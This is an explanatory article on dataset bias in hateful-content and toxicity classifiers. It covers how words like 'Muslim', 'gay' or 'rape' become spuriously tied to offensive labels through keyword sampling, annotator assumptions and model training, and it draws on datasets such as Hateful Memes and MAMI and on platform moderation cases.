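# Dataset bias in hateful-content classifiers: why harmless images are flagged for identity and violence words

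## What the classifiers do and what goes wrong

A hateful-content classifier is a machine-learning model that gives a social media post a score or label for hatefulness. Social media companies use these models to find posts that break their rules, and researchers have built many for memes, which are images with short text laid over them. A well-documented fault of these models is that they often flag harmless posts for containing a word such as "Muslim", "Jewish" or "rape", or a picture of a member of a group. *On Explaining Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Models* (Hee, Lee and Chong, 2022) gives the example of a meme captioned "goat meat is very popular in Islamic countries", which the classifier labelled hateful although the dataset's label was "not hateful".

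The errors start in the training data, which consists of thousands of posts that people have labelled. If the word "Muslim" appears mostly in attacks on Muslims, a model can get most of its answers right by treating the word as a sign of hate. It will then wrongly flag recipes, prayers and news reports that contain the word.

A harmless post that the classifier labels offensive is a false positive, and the false positive rate is the share of all harmless posts that it labels this way. An offensive post that it lets through is a false negative. ("Offensive" is the general word here; individual datasets call their positive label hateful, toxic or misogynous.)

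### From a meme to a score

The classifier takes an image and the text on it as input. On a platform, the text is part of the image, so optical character recognition (software that turns pictures of letters into characters) has to read it first. The classifier then labels the post as offensive or not. It usually does this by computing a score between 0 and 1, and whoever runs the model chooses the threshold above which a post counts as offensive.

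The model needs both the image and the text because either can be harmless alone. Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020), in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, illustrate this with the line "love the way you smell today", which is a compliment over a photo of roses but an insult over a photo of a skunk.

VisualBERT, the model that flagged the goat-meat meme, combines text and image early. A program splits the text into words and fragments of words ("dishwasher" becomes "dish", "wash" and "er"). An object detector picks out regions of the image, 100 in Hee and colleagues' set-up, and describes each region as a list of numbers. All these pieces then pass together through 12 layers of computation. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention updates every piece with a weighted mix of the others, so the numbers that stand for "dishwasher" can depend on whether the picture shows a woman. A small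 network at the end turns the result into a score.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, keeps the image and text separate for longer, processing each in its own network. OpenAI trained the two networks together on 400 million captioned images from the web, so that they produce similar lists of numbers for an image and its caption. This training used no hate labels. To build a meme classifier, developers combine CLIP's numbers for the image and the text, then train another small network to produce the score.

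In both cases the developers start from a model with general training and fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled memes. Each label is the answer that human annotators settled on for that meme. The model scores a batch of memes, and an algorithm measures how far the scores are from the labels and slightly adjusts the model's internal weights to shrink the gap. Kiela and colleagues chose to run 22,000 of these updates.

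The model learns what counts as hateful only from the labels, without a definition of hate. Anything in a meme that helps predict the label will therefore reduce the error, whether or not it makes the meme hateful. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but is not what makes the content offensive. A shortcut is a decision rule built on such a link.

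A shortcut can also give the right answer, which makes it hard to notice. *Detecting Harmful Memes and Their Targets* (2021) describes a model that correctly rated a meme as "very harmful", but an explanation method showed that Donald Trump's face had contributed heavily to the rating. The dataset of COVID-19 memes contained many pictures of Trump, and most of those memes were labeled "very harmful". His face would also raise the score of a harmless meme.

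### Hateful Memes and MAMI

Much of the evidence on memes comes from two datasets. Facebook's AI researchers released one of them, Hateful Memes, in 2020, with 10,000 memes each labeled hateful or not. Kiela and colleagues define hate speech as a direct or indirect attack on people based on characteristics such as ethnicity, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability or immigration status. An attack means violent or dehumanizing speech, a statement of inferiority, or a call for exclusion or segregation, and mocking a hate crime also counts. They make exceptions for attacks on terrorist groups and for attacks on celebrities that are unrelated to a protected characteristic, but equating a terrorist group with everyone of some ethnicity is hateful. To apply this definition correctly, a classifier has to distinguish between posts that use nearly all the same words.

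Annotators created the images in Hateful Memes by rebuilding memes from public US social media groups on stock photographs from Getty Images, which settled the licensing and left an exact record of the text. Models tested on the dataset therefore receive text without the errors that optical character recognition would introduce on a platform.

Half of the memes in the development and test sets are hateful, and in most of these the hate comes from the combination of image and text. Most of the harmless half consists of benign confounders, which are copies of hateful memes with the image or text replaced so that they are no longer hateful. The even split makes accuracy easy to interpret, but on real platforms hateful posts are a small minority. When the dataset came out, trained annotators matched the official labels on 84.7% of the test memes, and the most accurate model, a version of VisualBERT,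 matched them on 69.5%.

MAMI, short for Multimedia Automatic Misogyny Identification, asks a narrower question. Fersini, Gasparini and colleagues (2022), in *SemEval-2022 Task 5*, set it up as a public competition, with 10,000 memes for training and 1,000 for testing. A system has to decide whether a meme is misogynous and, if so, of which type. Balducci, Rizzi and Fersini, in *Misogynous Memes Recognition*, define the four types, which can overlap:

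- Shaming insults women for their bodies, or for breaking expectations about how women should look and behave.
- Stereotype reduces a woman to a fixed idea of her role, personality or domestic habits.
- Objectification treats a woman as an object.
- Violence shows physical violence against women or calls for it.

MAMI labels memes only for misogyny, so a meme that attacks Muslims but not women belongs in its negative class. "Harmless" always means harmless by the dataset's own rule. Both datasets are still in use, and *Demystifying Hateful Content* (2025) evaluates its method on them.

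### Correlated words, real slurs and disputed labels

Three situations look alike in a list of flagged posts but call for different remedies. In the first, a harmless post contains a word that is correlated with hate in the training data. The goat-meat meme is an example. "Islamic" is an ordinary adjective that no reasonable rule forbids, and it is connected with hate only because it appears in hateful training examples. The term "dataset bias" describes this error. Words that name or point to a social group (identity terms) and words for killing, assault or weapons (violence words) are prone to it, whatever the post means by them.

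Slurs are different because the word itself can break the rule. *South Africa Slurs* (2022), a decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, concerns a Facebook post about race and wealth in South Africa. The post made a political argument, but it also called the people it addressed by two racial slurs, and Facebook removed it under a policy that prohibits slurs aimed at people because of their race. A classifier that reacted to those two words would have used the feature that the policy prohibits. It could still wrongly flag a post that quotes a slur to condemn it, but removing a spurious correlation from the data would not fix that error, which comes from failing to read context. Hateful Memes provides little evidence about slurs because its creators filtered out memes containing them at the start. When they later sorted the attacks in the development set by type,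 slurs made up 2%.

In the remaining situation, the classifier's output contradicts the label and it is unclear which is wrong. Hee and colleagues list as a false positive a meme that shows a woman with the text "I ordered a dishwasher and they sent me a sandwich maker", which is officially labeled "not hateful". Yet they also call "dishwasher" a common sexist slur, and Kiela and colleagues count equating women with dishwashers or sandwich makers as dehumanizing. Many readers would agree with the classifier's answer here. The classifier may well have used a shortcut, since "dishwasher" and "sandwich" contributed most to the score, but its answer could still be right.

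Disputed labels limit how precisely anyone can count false positives. If trained annotators disagree with the official label on about 15% of the Hateful Memes test set, some of a model's "errors" will be on memes that people also disagree about. Cases like the goat-meat meme, which is hard to read as an attack, are better evidence of dataset bias.

### Mistakes on real platforms

On June 28, 2020, YouTube blocked the channel of Antonio Radić, who runs one of its most popular chess channels, during a podcast with the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura. YouTube cited "harmful and dangerous" content, restored the channel within 24 hours and never gave a more specific reason. Radić guessed that talk of "black against white" had set off an automatic filter. Nobody outside YouTube can confirm this, but Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh (2020), in *Are Chess Discussions Racist?*, tested whether classifiers could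 mistake chess talk for hate speech. They ran two academic text classifiers, one trained on Twitter posts and one on posts from a white supremacist forum, on 681,995 comments from five YouTube chess channels. They read 1,000 of the flagged comments and found that 82.4% were harmless, 11.9% were hate speech and the rest were unclear. One harmless comment begins "White's attack on Black is brutal". They suspect that words like "black", "white", "attack" and "threat" caused the false flags, but they did not test this by removing the words.

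The 82.4% is the share of flagged comments that were harmless, which can be very different from the false positive rate, the share of harmless comments that were flagged. The Twitter-trained classifier flagged only 1.25% of all the comments, and in a sample of 100 of those, 87 were harmless. Its false positive rate was therefore roughly 1%, which would look excellent on a test set that is half hateful. But because hardly anyone posts hate on chess channels, most of the comments flagged there are harmless even at that rate.

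In the Oversight Board's *Wampum belt* case, an Indigenous artist from North America posted a picture in August 2021 of a belt of woven shells, a traditional art form. The belt told the story of unmarked graves discovered at a former residential school for Indigenous children in Canada. Its title, "Kill the Indian/ Save the Man", quotes the army officer who set up the first federal boarding school for Indigenous children in the United States. One of Meta's classifiers marked the post as possible hate speech with low confidence, and another predicted a large audience, so the system sent the post to a human reviewer, who removed it. A second reviewer rejected the artist's appeal. Meta restored the post after the Board took up the case, and the Board called the content "unambiguously not hate speech".

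This is weaker evidence about classifiers than it first appears. The model's confidence was low, and two people made the actual decision. Meta also gave the Oversight Board no data on the classifier's performance, saying it had not had time to prepare them, so it remains unclear whether "kill" next to "Indian" triggered the flag. The case is better evidence of whom such errors harm. People describe their own history, religion or sexuality in many of the words that others use to attack them, so false positives tied to those words tend to affect the groups the rules are meant to protect. The Board thought that an accusation of hate speech, once confirmed on appeal, might lead such users to censor themselves. It also found that Meta had never studied how often it wrongly removed art or posts by Indigenous people, and warned that a system can perform well on average but badly on a small category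 like this one.

Missed hate also harms people, and changing a classifier's threshold mostly shifts the harm from one group to another. Meta's recent history roughly illustrates this. In January 2025 the company said its automated systems were making too many mistakes and cut back its proactive searches for violations. According to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, Facebook took action on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, the fewest since 2018, and Meta reported about half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States as in the previous quarter. SMEX, a digital rights organization, objected that a company makes fewer mistakes when it looks for fewer violations. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* covers a report on abuse of US lawmakers that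 counted 6,900 hateful comments before the change and more than 30,000 after it.

Meta has since begun to publish the share of its removals that were correct. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% and 92% for the first half of 2026. These figures are a poor measure of accuracy on hate speech because they cover every rule at once and, as Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains, mostly reflect the areas with the most removals. In early 2025 Facebook removed 366 million pieces of spam, more than a hundred times what it removed for hate, so even if every hate removal had been wrong, the overall figure would have changed by less than one percentage point. Meta also counts its human reviewers' errors as false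 positives, so the classifiers' share of the mistakes is unknown.

By June 2026, large language models had taken over about half of Meta's review requests from human reviewers, according to *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). Meta says the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. In *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), employees say the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. Both could be true, since the average over all violations can improve even if the systems wrongly remove harmless posts about a particular group more often.

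## How identity and violence words become tied to offensive labels

Researchers build a training set by collecting posts and having annotators label them. A word can become tied to the offensive label at either step. The tie may also exist before collection, because people who attack a group usually name it.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) used 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. Annotators had marked comments as toxic if they were rude or unreasonable enough to make someone leave the discussion. Early classifiers trained on these comments gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments.

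To get from these figures to the chance that a comment containing "gay" is toxic, one also needs the overall share of toxic comments. It was 9.6% in the test set, which came from the same source. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{toxic} \mid \text{gay}) = \frac{P(\text{gay} \mid \text{toxic}) \times P(\text{toxic})}{P(\text{gay})} = \frac{0.03 \times 0.096}{0.005} \approx 0.58$$

Roughly 640 comments contain "gay", and about 370 of those are toxic. A rule that labeled every comment containing "gay" as toxic would be right more often than not.

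The same calculation for "black" gives 11%, barely above the 9.6% for comments in general. The last column below gives the result for other terms in Dixon and colleagues' list.

| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Chance that a comment with the term is toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
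| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 12% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 10% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

The published percentages are rounded and some of the terms are rare (only about 130 comments contain "muslim"), so the results for those terms are rough. But the differences between terms are large. Much of the gap between "gay" and "black" or "white" is probably because "gay" is often used as an insult, while "black" and "white" are also colors.

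This correlation did not require searching for "gay". *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) reports that an extended version of the dataset combined random comments with additional comments from users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. The 58% therefore mostly reflects how people on those pages used the word.

The link between "gay" and toxicity also reflects how rarely commenters used the word harmlessly. The dataset has only about 270 non-toxic comments containing it. Dixon and colleagues point out that their models could in principle learn to use context, but that with so few examples, ignoring it adds little to their training error. Toxic comments also tend to be short, so a short, harmless comment like "I am a gay man" is probably especially rare.

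### Searching for hate by keyword

Abuse is rare enough that finding it by random sampling takes a lot of annotation. Wiegand and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, so annotators who read 10,000 random tweets would find between 10 and 300. Many dataset creators therefore start from a list of slurs or contentious topics and download the posts that match. The 2022 survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* calls this topic-biased sampling.

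In 2016, Waseem and Hovy built one of the most widely used hate speech datasets by searching Twitter for 17 terms and labeling more than 16,000 of the tweets as racist, sexist or neither. Many of the tweets were about whether women should be football commentators, and many of those were sexist.

Wiegand and colleagues ranked words by how strongly they were associated with abuse, using pointwise mutual information (PMI). PMI is the logarithm of the ratio between how often a word and a label occur together and how often they would do so by chance. For "gay" in the Wikipedia comments, the ratio is 3% divided by 0.5%, or 6. The words most strongly tied to abuse in Waseem and Hovy's tweets included "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". In a Twitter dataset that Founta and others had built from a nearly random sample, the top ten were all swear words, slurs and insults.

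Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on Waseem and Hovy's dataset and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned "football" or "sport". It flagged 70% of them. The researchers read the tweets and found that at most 5% were abusive.

These words also inflated the classifier's measured performance. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its flags that are correct with the share of abuse it finds, was 80.5 out of 100 on held-out tweets from the same dataset. F1 fell to 74.7 when Wiegand and colleagues deleted 25 topic words. The original classifier scored only 53 to 62 on five other datasets. Some of that drop must come from the datasets' different definitions of abuse. But classifiers trained on the Wikipedia comments and on Founta's tweets, both nearly random samples, lost only two or three points when tested on each other's data.

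Identity terms become tied to the abusive label in the same way as "football". In a 2012 dataset by Warner and Hirschberg, almost 80% of the 256 uses of "Jew" occur in abusive posts, which leaves about fifty harmless uses for a model to learn from. In another dataset, drawn from Facebook pages on topics that attract abuse, even common Arabic names such as Azan and Nahid correlate strongly with the abusive label.

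A few prolific users can make the problem worse. One account wrote 99% of the racist tweets in Waseem and Hovy's dataset, and two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier trained on these tweets may learn to treat those users' favorite words and topics as signs of racism or sexism.

Searching for slurs instead of topics mostly turns up casual swearing. For a 2017 dataset, Davidson, Warmsley and others collected tweets containing terms from Hatebase, an online list of hate speech terms. Annotators judged 19,190 of the 24,783 tweets offensive but not hateful, and 1,430 hateful. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) compares this dataset with two others and finds that the more keywords a dataset contains, the smaller the share of real abuse among its offensive posts. Only 17% of the Hatebase tweets are neither hateful nor offensive, so the harmless class is small here too.

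When and where data is collected also matters. *Directions in Abusive Language Training Data* (2020), a review of 63 datasets, describes nearly all of them as "radically unrepresentative". According to the review, a short collection period can tie a dataset to one event, and researchers have sampled far-right communities more than far-left ones, so most classifiers learn right-wing styles of speech along with the core features of hate.

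### Meme sites, dishwashers and chloroform

People who build meme datasets also choose which websites to take memes from. Sites often stamp their names on the images, so the names end up in the extracted text. In *Recognizing misogynous memes*, Rizzi, Gasparini and colleagues (2023) found that some of the sites used for the MAMI dataset had supplied only misogynous memes, which makes those sites' names excellent predictors of misogyny in that dataset.

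They found this with a score that measures how strongly a word or picture element leans toward the misogynous label:

$$S(e) = \frac{1}{|M_e|} \sum_{m \in M_e} \Big[ P(c^+ \mid T_m) - P(c^+ \mid T_m \setminus \{e\}) \Big]$$

Here $e$ is a word in the text or a tag that image-recognition software has given the picture, such as "woman" or "cat". $M_e$ is the set of memes that contain $e$, $T_m$ is the set of all words and tags in meme $m$, and $c^+$ is the misogynous label. The score is the estimated probability that a meme is misogynous minus the same estimate with $e$ left out, averaged over all memes that contain $e$. It runs from −1 to 1, and is positive if $e$ raises the probability of the misogynous label, negative if $e$ lowers it, and near zero if $e$ makes little difference.

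The probabilities come from naive Bayes, a simple method that counts how often each element occurs in each class and multiplies the frequencies as if the elements were independent. Suppose the other words and tags in a meme put the probability at 50%, and "dishwasher" is seven times as common in misogynous memes as in the rest (an invented figure). Adding the word raises the probability to 7/8, or about 88%, so this meme contributes 0.38 to the average. If the rest of the meme already puts the probability at 95%, the word can add at most 0.05. A word that appears mainly in blatantly misogynous memes can therefore get a modest score despite a strong correlation.

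Balducci and colleagues computed the score on MAMI's training memes. "Demotivational", which comes from the name of a meme site, ranks highest at 0.39, just above "dishwasher" at 0.38. "Whore", at 0.35, was one of the search terms that MAMI's creators used to find memes. "Chloroform" scores 0.30 though it was not a search term, presumably because of jokes about drugging women. Some words therefore score high because of how the memes were gathered and others because of what misogynists joke about, and the score does not distinguish between the two.

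Image tags are less strongly associated with misogyny than words are. "Woman", "earring" and "lip" have the highest score of any tag, at 0.11. The tag "gun" scores −0.17, so memes that show a gun are less likely to be labelled misogynous, even though MAMI counts violence against women as misogyny. This is probably because most gun memes have nothing to do with women. In a dataset that labels threats of every kind, the same tag could easily have a positive score.

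The second decimal of these scores means little, because each score depends on the other elements in the meme and so changes with the list of tags. Rizzi and colleagues, who also used MAMI but only 14 hand-picked image tags, got 0.34 for "dishwasher", 0.29 for "demotivational" and 0.17 for "woman".

In the MAMI training set, the words "rape" and "feminist" also appear almost entirely in misogynous memes. Kumari, Sinha and Ekbal (2024), in *Unintended Bias Detection and Mitigation in Misogynous Memes*, give the frequency of "rape" as 0.176% in the whole training set and 0.344% in the misogynous class. For "feminist", the figures are 0.455% and 0.889%. The training set has exactly 5,000 misogynous memes and 5,000 others, so a word that never appeared in the non-misogynous half would be twice as frequent in the misogynous class as overall. Both words are close to that limit, and by Bayes' rule,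 about 98% of the training memes containing each word are misogynous.

The 98% is approximate because Kumari and colleagues do not define their percentages. The same calculation for "sandwich" gives 102%, which is impossible for shares of memes, so they probably counted shares of all words. Their list also includes "hooker", even though it is less than half as frequent in the misogynous class as in the whole dataset.

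Their figures show a much weaker link between some of the same words and the hateful label in Hateful Memes. About 36% of the training memes in that dataset are hateful. By the same rough calculation, the share is about 65% among those that contain "muslims" and 44% among those that contain "dishwasher", which appears almost exclusively in misogynous memes in MAMI.

### Annotators who lack context

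Annotators usually see a post without knowing who wrote it or to whom. In African American English, a dialect that many but not all African Americans use, "I saw his ass yesterday" simply means "I saw him yesterday". In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) entered both sentences into Perspective, a public toxicity classifier from a Google sister company. Perspective, which had learned from annotators who judged the text alone, gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%.

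Sap and colleagues estimated the dialect of each tweet in two datasets with a language model based on census data and tweet locations. In the Hatebase tweets, the probability that a tweet was in African American English correlated with the "offensive" label at 0.42. They then trained a classifier on this dataset and tested it on held-out tweets. Among tweets that annotators had not found offensive, it wrongly flagged 46% of those in African American English and 9% of those in white-aligned English.

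Those numbers alone do not show that annotators are to blame, since a search for Hatebase terms would already have skewed which tweets in each dialect got into the dataset. So Sap and colleagues asked paid annotators whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend someone, and told some of them the tweet's likely dialect. Annotators who were not told the dialect said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. The figure was 33.1% among those who were told, and 30.1% among those whose instructions also encouraged them to think about the author's likely race. Three quarters of the annotators were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. But the tweets were the same for every group, so at least part of the original rating depended on what annotators assumed about the speaker.

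In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found a similar gap across five Twitter datasets. They trained a simple word-based classifier on each dataset and ran it on tweets by users whose language resembled that of Black or white Americans. The classifier trained on the Hatebase tweets labeled 17% of tweets in the Black-aligned group as offensive, compared with 6.5% in the white-aligned group. The one clear exception was the "racism" label in Waseem and Hovy's dataset, which the classifier rarely assigned to tweets from either group.

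Vocabulary explains some of this gap. One reclaimed slur, which many Black speakers use among themselves as an ordinary word, appeared in 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned tweets. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing the same word, the gap usually shrank but did not disappear. They had no human labels for these tweets, so they could compare how often the classifiers flagged each group's tweets but not how often the flags were wrong.

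Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, sorted Founta's tweets by topic and found that most topics had no association with dialect, but a few were both typical of African American English and disproportionately likely to be labeled abusive. A 2022 study by Sap and others, reviewed in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language that way.

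One explanation is that people who do not speak the dialect react to swearing that its speakers barely notice. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) notes that non-speakers often hear the dialect as obscene. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested a similar idea on emotion labels. Ratings by models and by annotators from outside the community were more closely tied to profanity-related features of the dialect than were ratings by African American annotators who spoke it. The models also wrongly detected anger more than twice as often in tweets written in the dialect as in other tweets. The study measured anger rather than hate, but an annotator who hears anger in a friendly greeting may well hear abuse in it too.

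Replacing human annotators with language models does not remove the problem. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organizations, and 18 of them rated texts in African American English as more toxic. The average difference in toxicity ratings was small (0.091, compared with 0.774 for how professional the text sounded), but combining the models' labels will not cancel out the bias if nearly all of them share it.

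All of these dialect studies used text. Annotators also label memes without knowing their authors or audiences, so the same effect could occur there, but its size in text is weak evidence of its size in memes.

### Misleading words that name no group

Collecting data without keyword searches does not fully solve the problem. In *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, Ramponi and Tonelli (2022) studied four text datasets built without such searches, from Reddit, Twitter, the social network Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. They ranked words and word fragments by their pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the hateful label on each platform, then averaged the rankings. Two annotators judged whether each of the top 200 items was potentially hateful and whether it referred to a minority identity.

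Ramponi and Tonelli call an item "authentic" if it may convey hate or profanity or typically appears in hateful contexts, and "spurious" if there is no good reason to expect it to predict hate. Among words that name a group, slurs are authentic, while "Muslim", "women" and "gay" are spurious. "Kill", "rape" and "stupid" are also authentic, although they don't name a group.

Some words that are spuriously linked to hateful labels name no group, such as "people", "country", "illegal", "kids" and "bunch". In Twitter data, "RT", the marker for a retweet, was one of the strongest predictors of a hateful label. A classifier trained on such data labeled a retweet saying "I'm mad at this" as hateful. Studies that look only at identity terms would miss this error, although it is less likely to affect any particular group.

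The two annotators sometimes disagreed about how to sort the terms. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.69 when they worked separately and 0.83 after they discussed their differences. Some of the remaining disputes were about word fragments, and others were about what a term means.

### When is a correlation spurious?

"Muslim" and "rape" both predict the hateful label, though neither word is hateful in itself. Ramponi and Tonelli classify the correlation as spurious for "Muslim" but authentic for "rape". Whether they are right depends on what makes a correlation spurious.

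Rizzi and colleagues call a set of examples biased if a feature correlates with the label there but not in the normal population. "Football" and "demotivational" are clearly biased features by this definition. Group names, however, often correlate with hate speech outside the dataset too, because hate speech is by definition about a group. A post that mentions Muslims is more likely to attack them than one that doesn't, so a classifier that ignores the mention loses useful information.

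Ramponi and Tonelli's own results partly support that view. They replaced the spurious identity terms in the training posts with a single placeholder and retrained their classifier. When trained on Twitter and tested on Stormfront, the original classifier flagged 40% of the harmless posts that contained such terms, and the retrained one flagged 12%. But F1 also fell, from 67.7 to 63.1, and it fell by a smaller amount for most other combinations of platforms. If the terms had been pure noise, removing them should not have lowered F1 on a new platform.

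The other test is whether the feature itself makes a post offensive. Dixon and colleagues argue similarly that a toxicity model is not meant to treat comments differently based on whom they are about. By this test, the correlation between "gay" and toxicity is spurious no matter how widely it holds.

The second test is better for deciding whether to remove a post. "Gay" is about 13 times as common in toxic Wikipedia comments as in non-toxic ones. If people used the word the same way on a platform where 1% of posts are toxic, which is within the range estimated for Twitter, about 11% of posts containing it would be toxic, rather than 58%. The word would still be evidence of toxicity, but a filter that removed posts because of it would be wrong almost nine times out of ten.

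The case is less clear if the score only decides which comments human moderators read first. Dixon and colleagues imagine a site that reviews every comment before publishing it. If the score were biased, moderators would review comments containing "gay" first, which would delay everyone else's comments.

Violence words deserve the same caution, even though Ramponi and Tonelli class them as authentic. "Rape" appears in threats and jokes, but also in news reports and survivors' accounts. MAMI contains almost no harmless memes with the word, so a model trained on it has hardly any examples of harmless uses to learn from.

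## How a model learns the shortcut from words and pictures

A very simple classifier might check only whether a comment contains the word "gay". It would have two adjustable numbers. The first is a base score for every comment, which training on the Wikipedia comments would bring close to 9.6%, the share of those comments that are toxic. The second is a weight, initially zero, that raises or lowers the score if "gay" is present.

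Training changes the weight to reduce the loss, which measures how far the scores are from the labels. The usual loss for one comment is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label, so confident mistakes add the most to it. About 370 of the comments with "gay" are toxic and about 270 are not, based on Dixon and colleagues' frequencies. While the weight is zero, all 640 get a score of 9.6%, and their combined loss is roughly 890.

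Each toxic comment pushes the weight up in proportion to the gap between its score and 1. Each harmless comment pushes it down in proportion to its score. At the start, the upward push is 370 × 0.904, or about 334, and the downward push is 270 × 0.096, or about 26. The weight therefore rises, and it stops when the score $p$ of these comments satisfies

$$370\,(1-p) = 270\,p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{370}{640} \approx 0.58$$

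The loss on the 640 comments has now halved to about 440. This process depends only on the two counts, not on whether the word makes a comment toxic.

If no harmless comment contained the word, nothing would push its weight down. The weight would keep rising until training ended or a penalty on large weights stopped it. "Rape" in the MAMI memes comes close to this case. About 98% of the training memes with the word are misogynous, so the upward and downward pushes balance only at a score of about 0.98.

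Bayes' rule gives the same 58%, and it also shows what the word does in a longer comment. "Gay" appears in 3% of toxic comments and about 0.23% of the others, so it multiplies the odds of toxicity by about 13:

$$\frac{P(\text{toxic} \mid \text{gay})}{P(\text{not toxic} \mid \text{gay})} = \frac{0.096}{0.904} \times \frac{0.03}{0.0023} \approx 0.106 \times 13 \approx 1.4$$

In a naive Bayes classifier, every other word also multiplies the odds by its own factor. The factors for "I", "am", "a" and "man" are presumably near 1, because these words are common everywhere. "I am a man" would then score about 10%, and "I am a gay man" would score about 58%, which is above a threshold of 0.5. Adding "gay" is enough to flag any comment whose other words put it above about 7%, so a comment whose other words make it look safer than average can still be flagged.

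### Why context doesn't rescue the model

Dixon and colleagues actually used convolutional neural networks as their classifiers, which respond to short runs of neighboring words. Such a network can, in principle, give "gay" a high weight after "you are so" and a low one after "I am a". A good rule of this kind would remove most of the remaining loss of 440.

Very few examples support each part of the rule. Suppose five of the 270 harmless comments contain the phrase "I am a gay" (an invented figure). At a score of 0.58, those five contribute about 4 to the loss. Learning the phrase can reduce the loss by at most that much, whereas the weight on the single word reduced it by about 450. A large network can also get the five comments right by memorizing something else about them, such as an article title or an unusual name. That lowers the training loss just as well but doesn't help the model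 classify a new comment containing "I am a gay man".

The shortage is worse for memes. The Hateful Memes dataset has 8,500 training memes, about a fifteenth of the number of Wikipedia comments, and a word's context includes the picture as well as the text. To learn when "Islamic" is harmless, a model would need training examples with the word in harmless captions over many different images.

### Text alone, picture alone, or the pair

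A rough formula separates the shortcuts available to a meme classifier. Let $t$ be 1 if the text contains a certain word and $v$ be 1 if the picture shows a certain thing, and 0 otherwise. The evidence for hatefulness is then

$$b + w_t\,t + w_v\,v + w_{tv}\,t\,v$$

where $b$ is the starting point, $w_t$ is the weight of the word, $w_v$ is the weight of the picture, and $w_{tv}$ counts only when both are present. Real networks have no such tidy terms, but they can behave as if they did. A text shortcut is a large $w_t$ that the word doesn't deserve, a picture shortcut is the same for $w_v$, and a paired shortcut sits in $w_{tv}$.

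Hee and colleagues think VisualBERT's mistake on the goat-meat meme came from a text shortcut, because self-attention linked "Islamic" to hardly any part of the image. They think its response to "dishwasher" depended on the word and the image together, because self-attention strongly linked fragments of that word to the region showing the woman. This evidence is suggestive at best, since they did not replace the woman with something else to see whether the score fell.

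Benign confounders work against shortcuts based on text alone or pictures alone. If the same text appears in one hateful meme and one harmless one, the first example raises the hatefulness score the model gives that text and the second lowers it, so the effects roughly cancel. The same happens with a repeated picture. Only the combination of text and picture still predicts the label. Kiela and colleagues built the dataset this way so that a system "has to be multimodal" to solve it.

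But confounders can't do this for every meme. Some texts are hateful over any picture, so they have no harmless counterpart. Kiela and colleagues found that when one modality alone made a meme hateful, it was almost always the text. Giving weight to the words in those memes, including group names, therefore still improves a model's predictions. *Labels or Input?* (2025) describes labels that remain correlated with words like "Muslim" or "Black", and it adds 2,479 neutral memes to Hateful Memes partly to test for such correlations. Confounders also leave intact rules that combine text and picture, even crude ones. A model that has learned to flag "woman plus dishwasher" from sexist jokes can also flag a photo of a woman repairing a dishwasher.

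A model can learn visual shortcuts from the way people search for memes when building a dataset. *SAFE-MEME* (Nandi, Sharma and Chakraborty, 2024) describes searching Google Images for phrases such as "Islamophobic Memes" and "Holocaust Trivialization Memes" to find harmful memes, and "funny memes" or "viral memes" to find harmless ones. Unless someone corrects for it, a collection like this will have many more pictures of Muslims on the hateful side, and a model can then treat clothing, skin color or a mosque in the background as evidence of hate.

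Nandi and colleagues also built a second dataset that can reveal such a shortcut. It pairs each image with three texts, one explicitly hateful, one implicitly hateful and one harmless, so a model that relies on the picture will give all three versions the same label. In the example they print, three open models labeled the harmless version, "It was a tragic fate", as some form of hate, while GPT-4o labeled all three versions correctly. But one example can't show whether the open models relied on the picture or tend to call memes hateful in general.

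Better evidence comes from filters for sexual images, which have the same learning problem as hate classifiers but receive no separate text. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three of these filters on ordinary photos. One of them, like many meme classifiers, is a small trained network on top of CLIP. On a set of captioned photos from the web, it flagged 18.5% of the images of women and 0.7% of the images of men. It flagged one of 11,685 photos without people.

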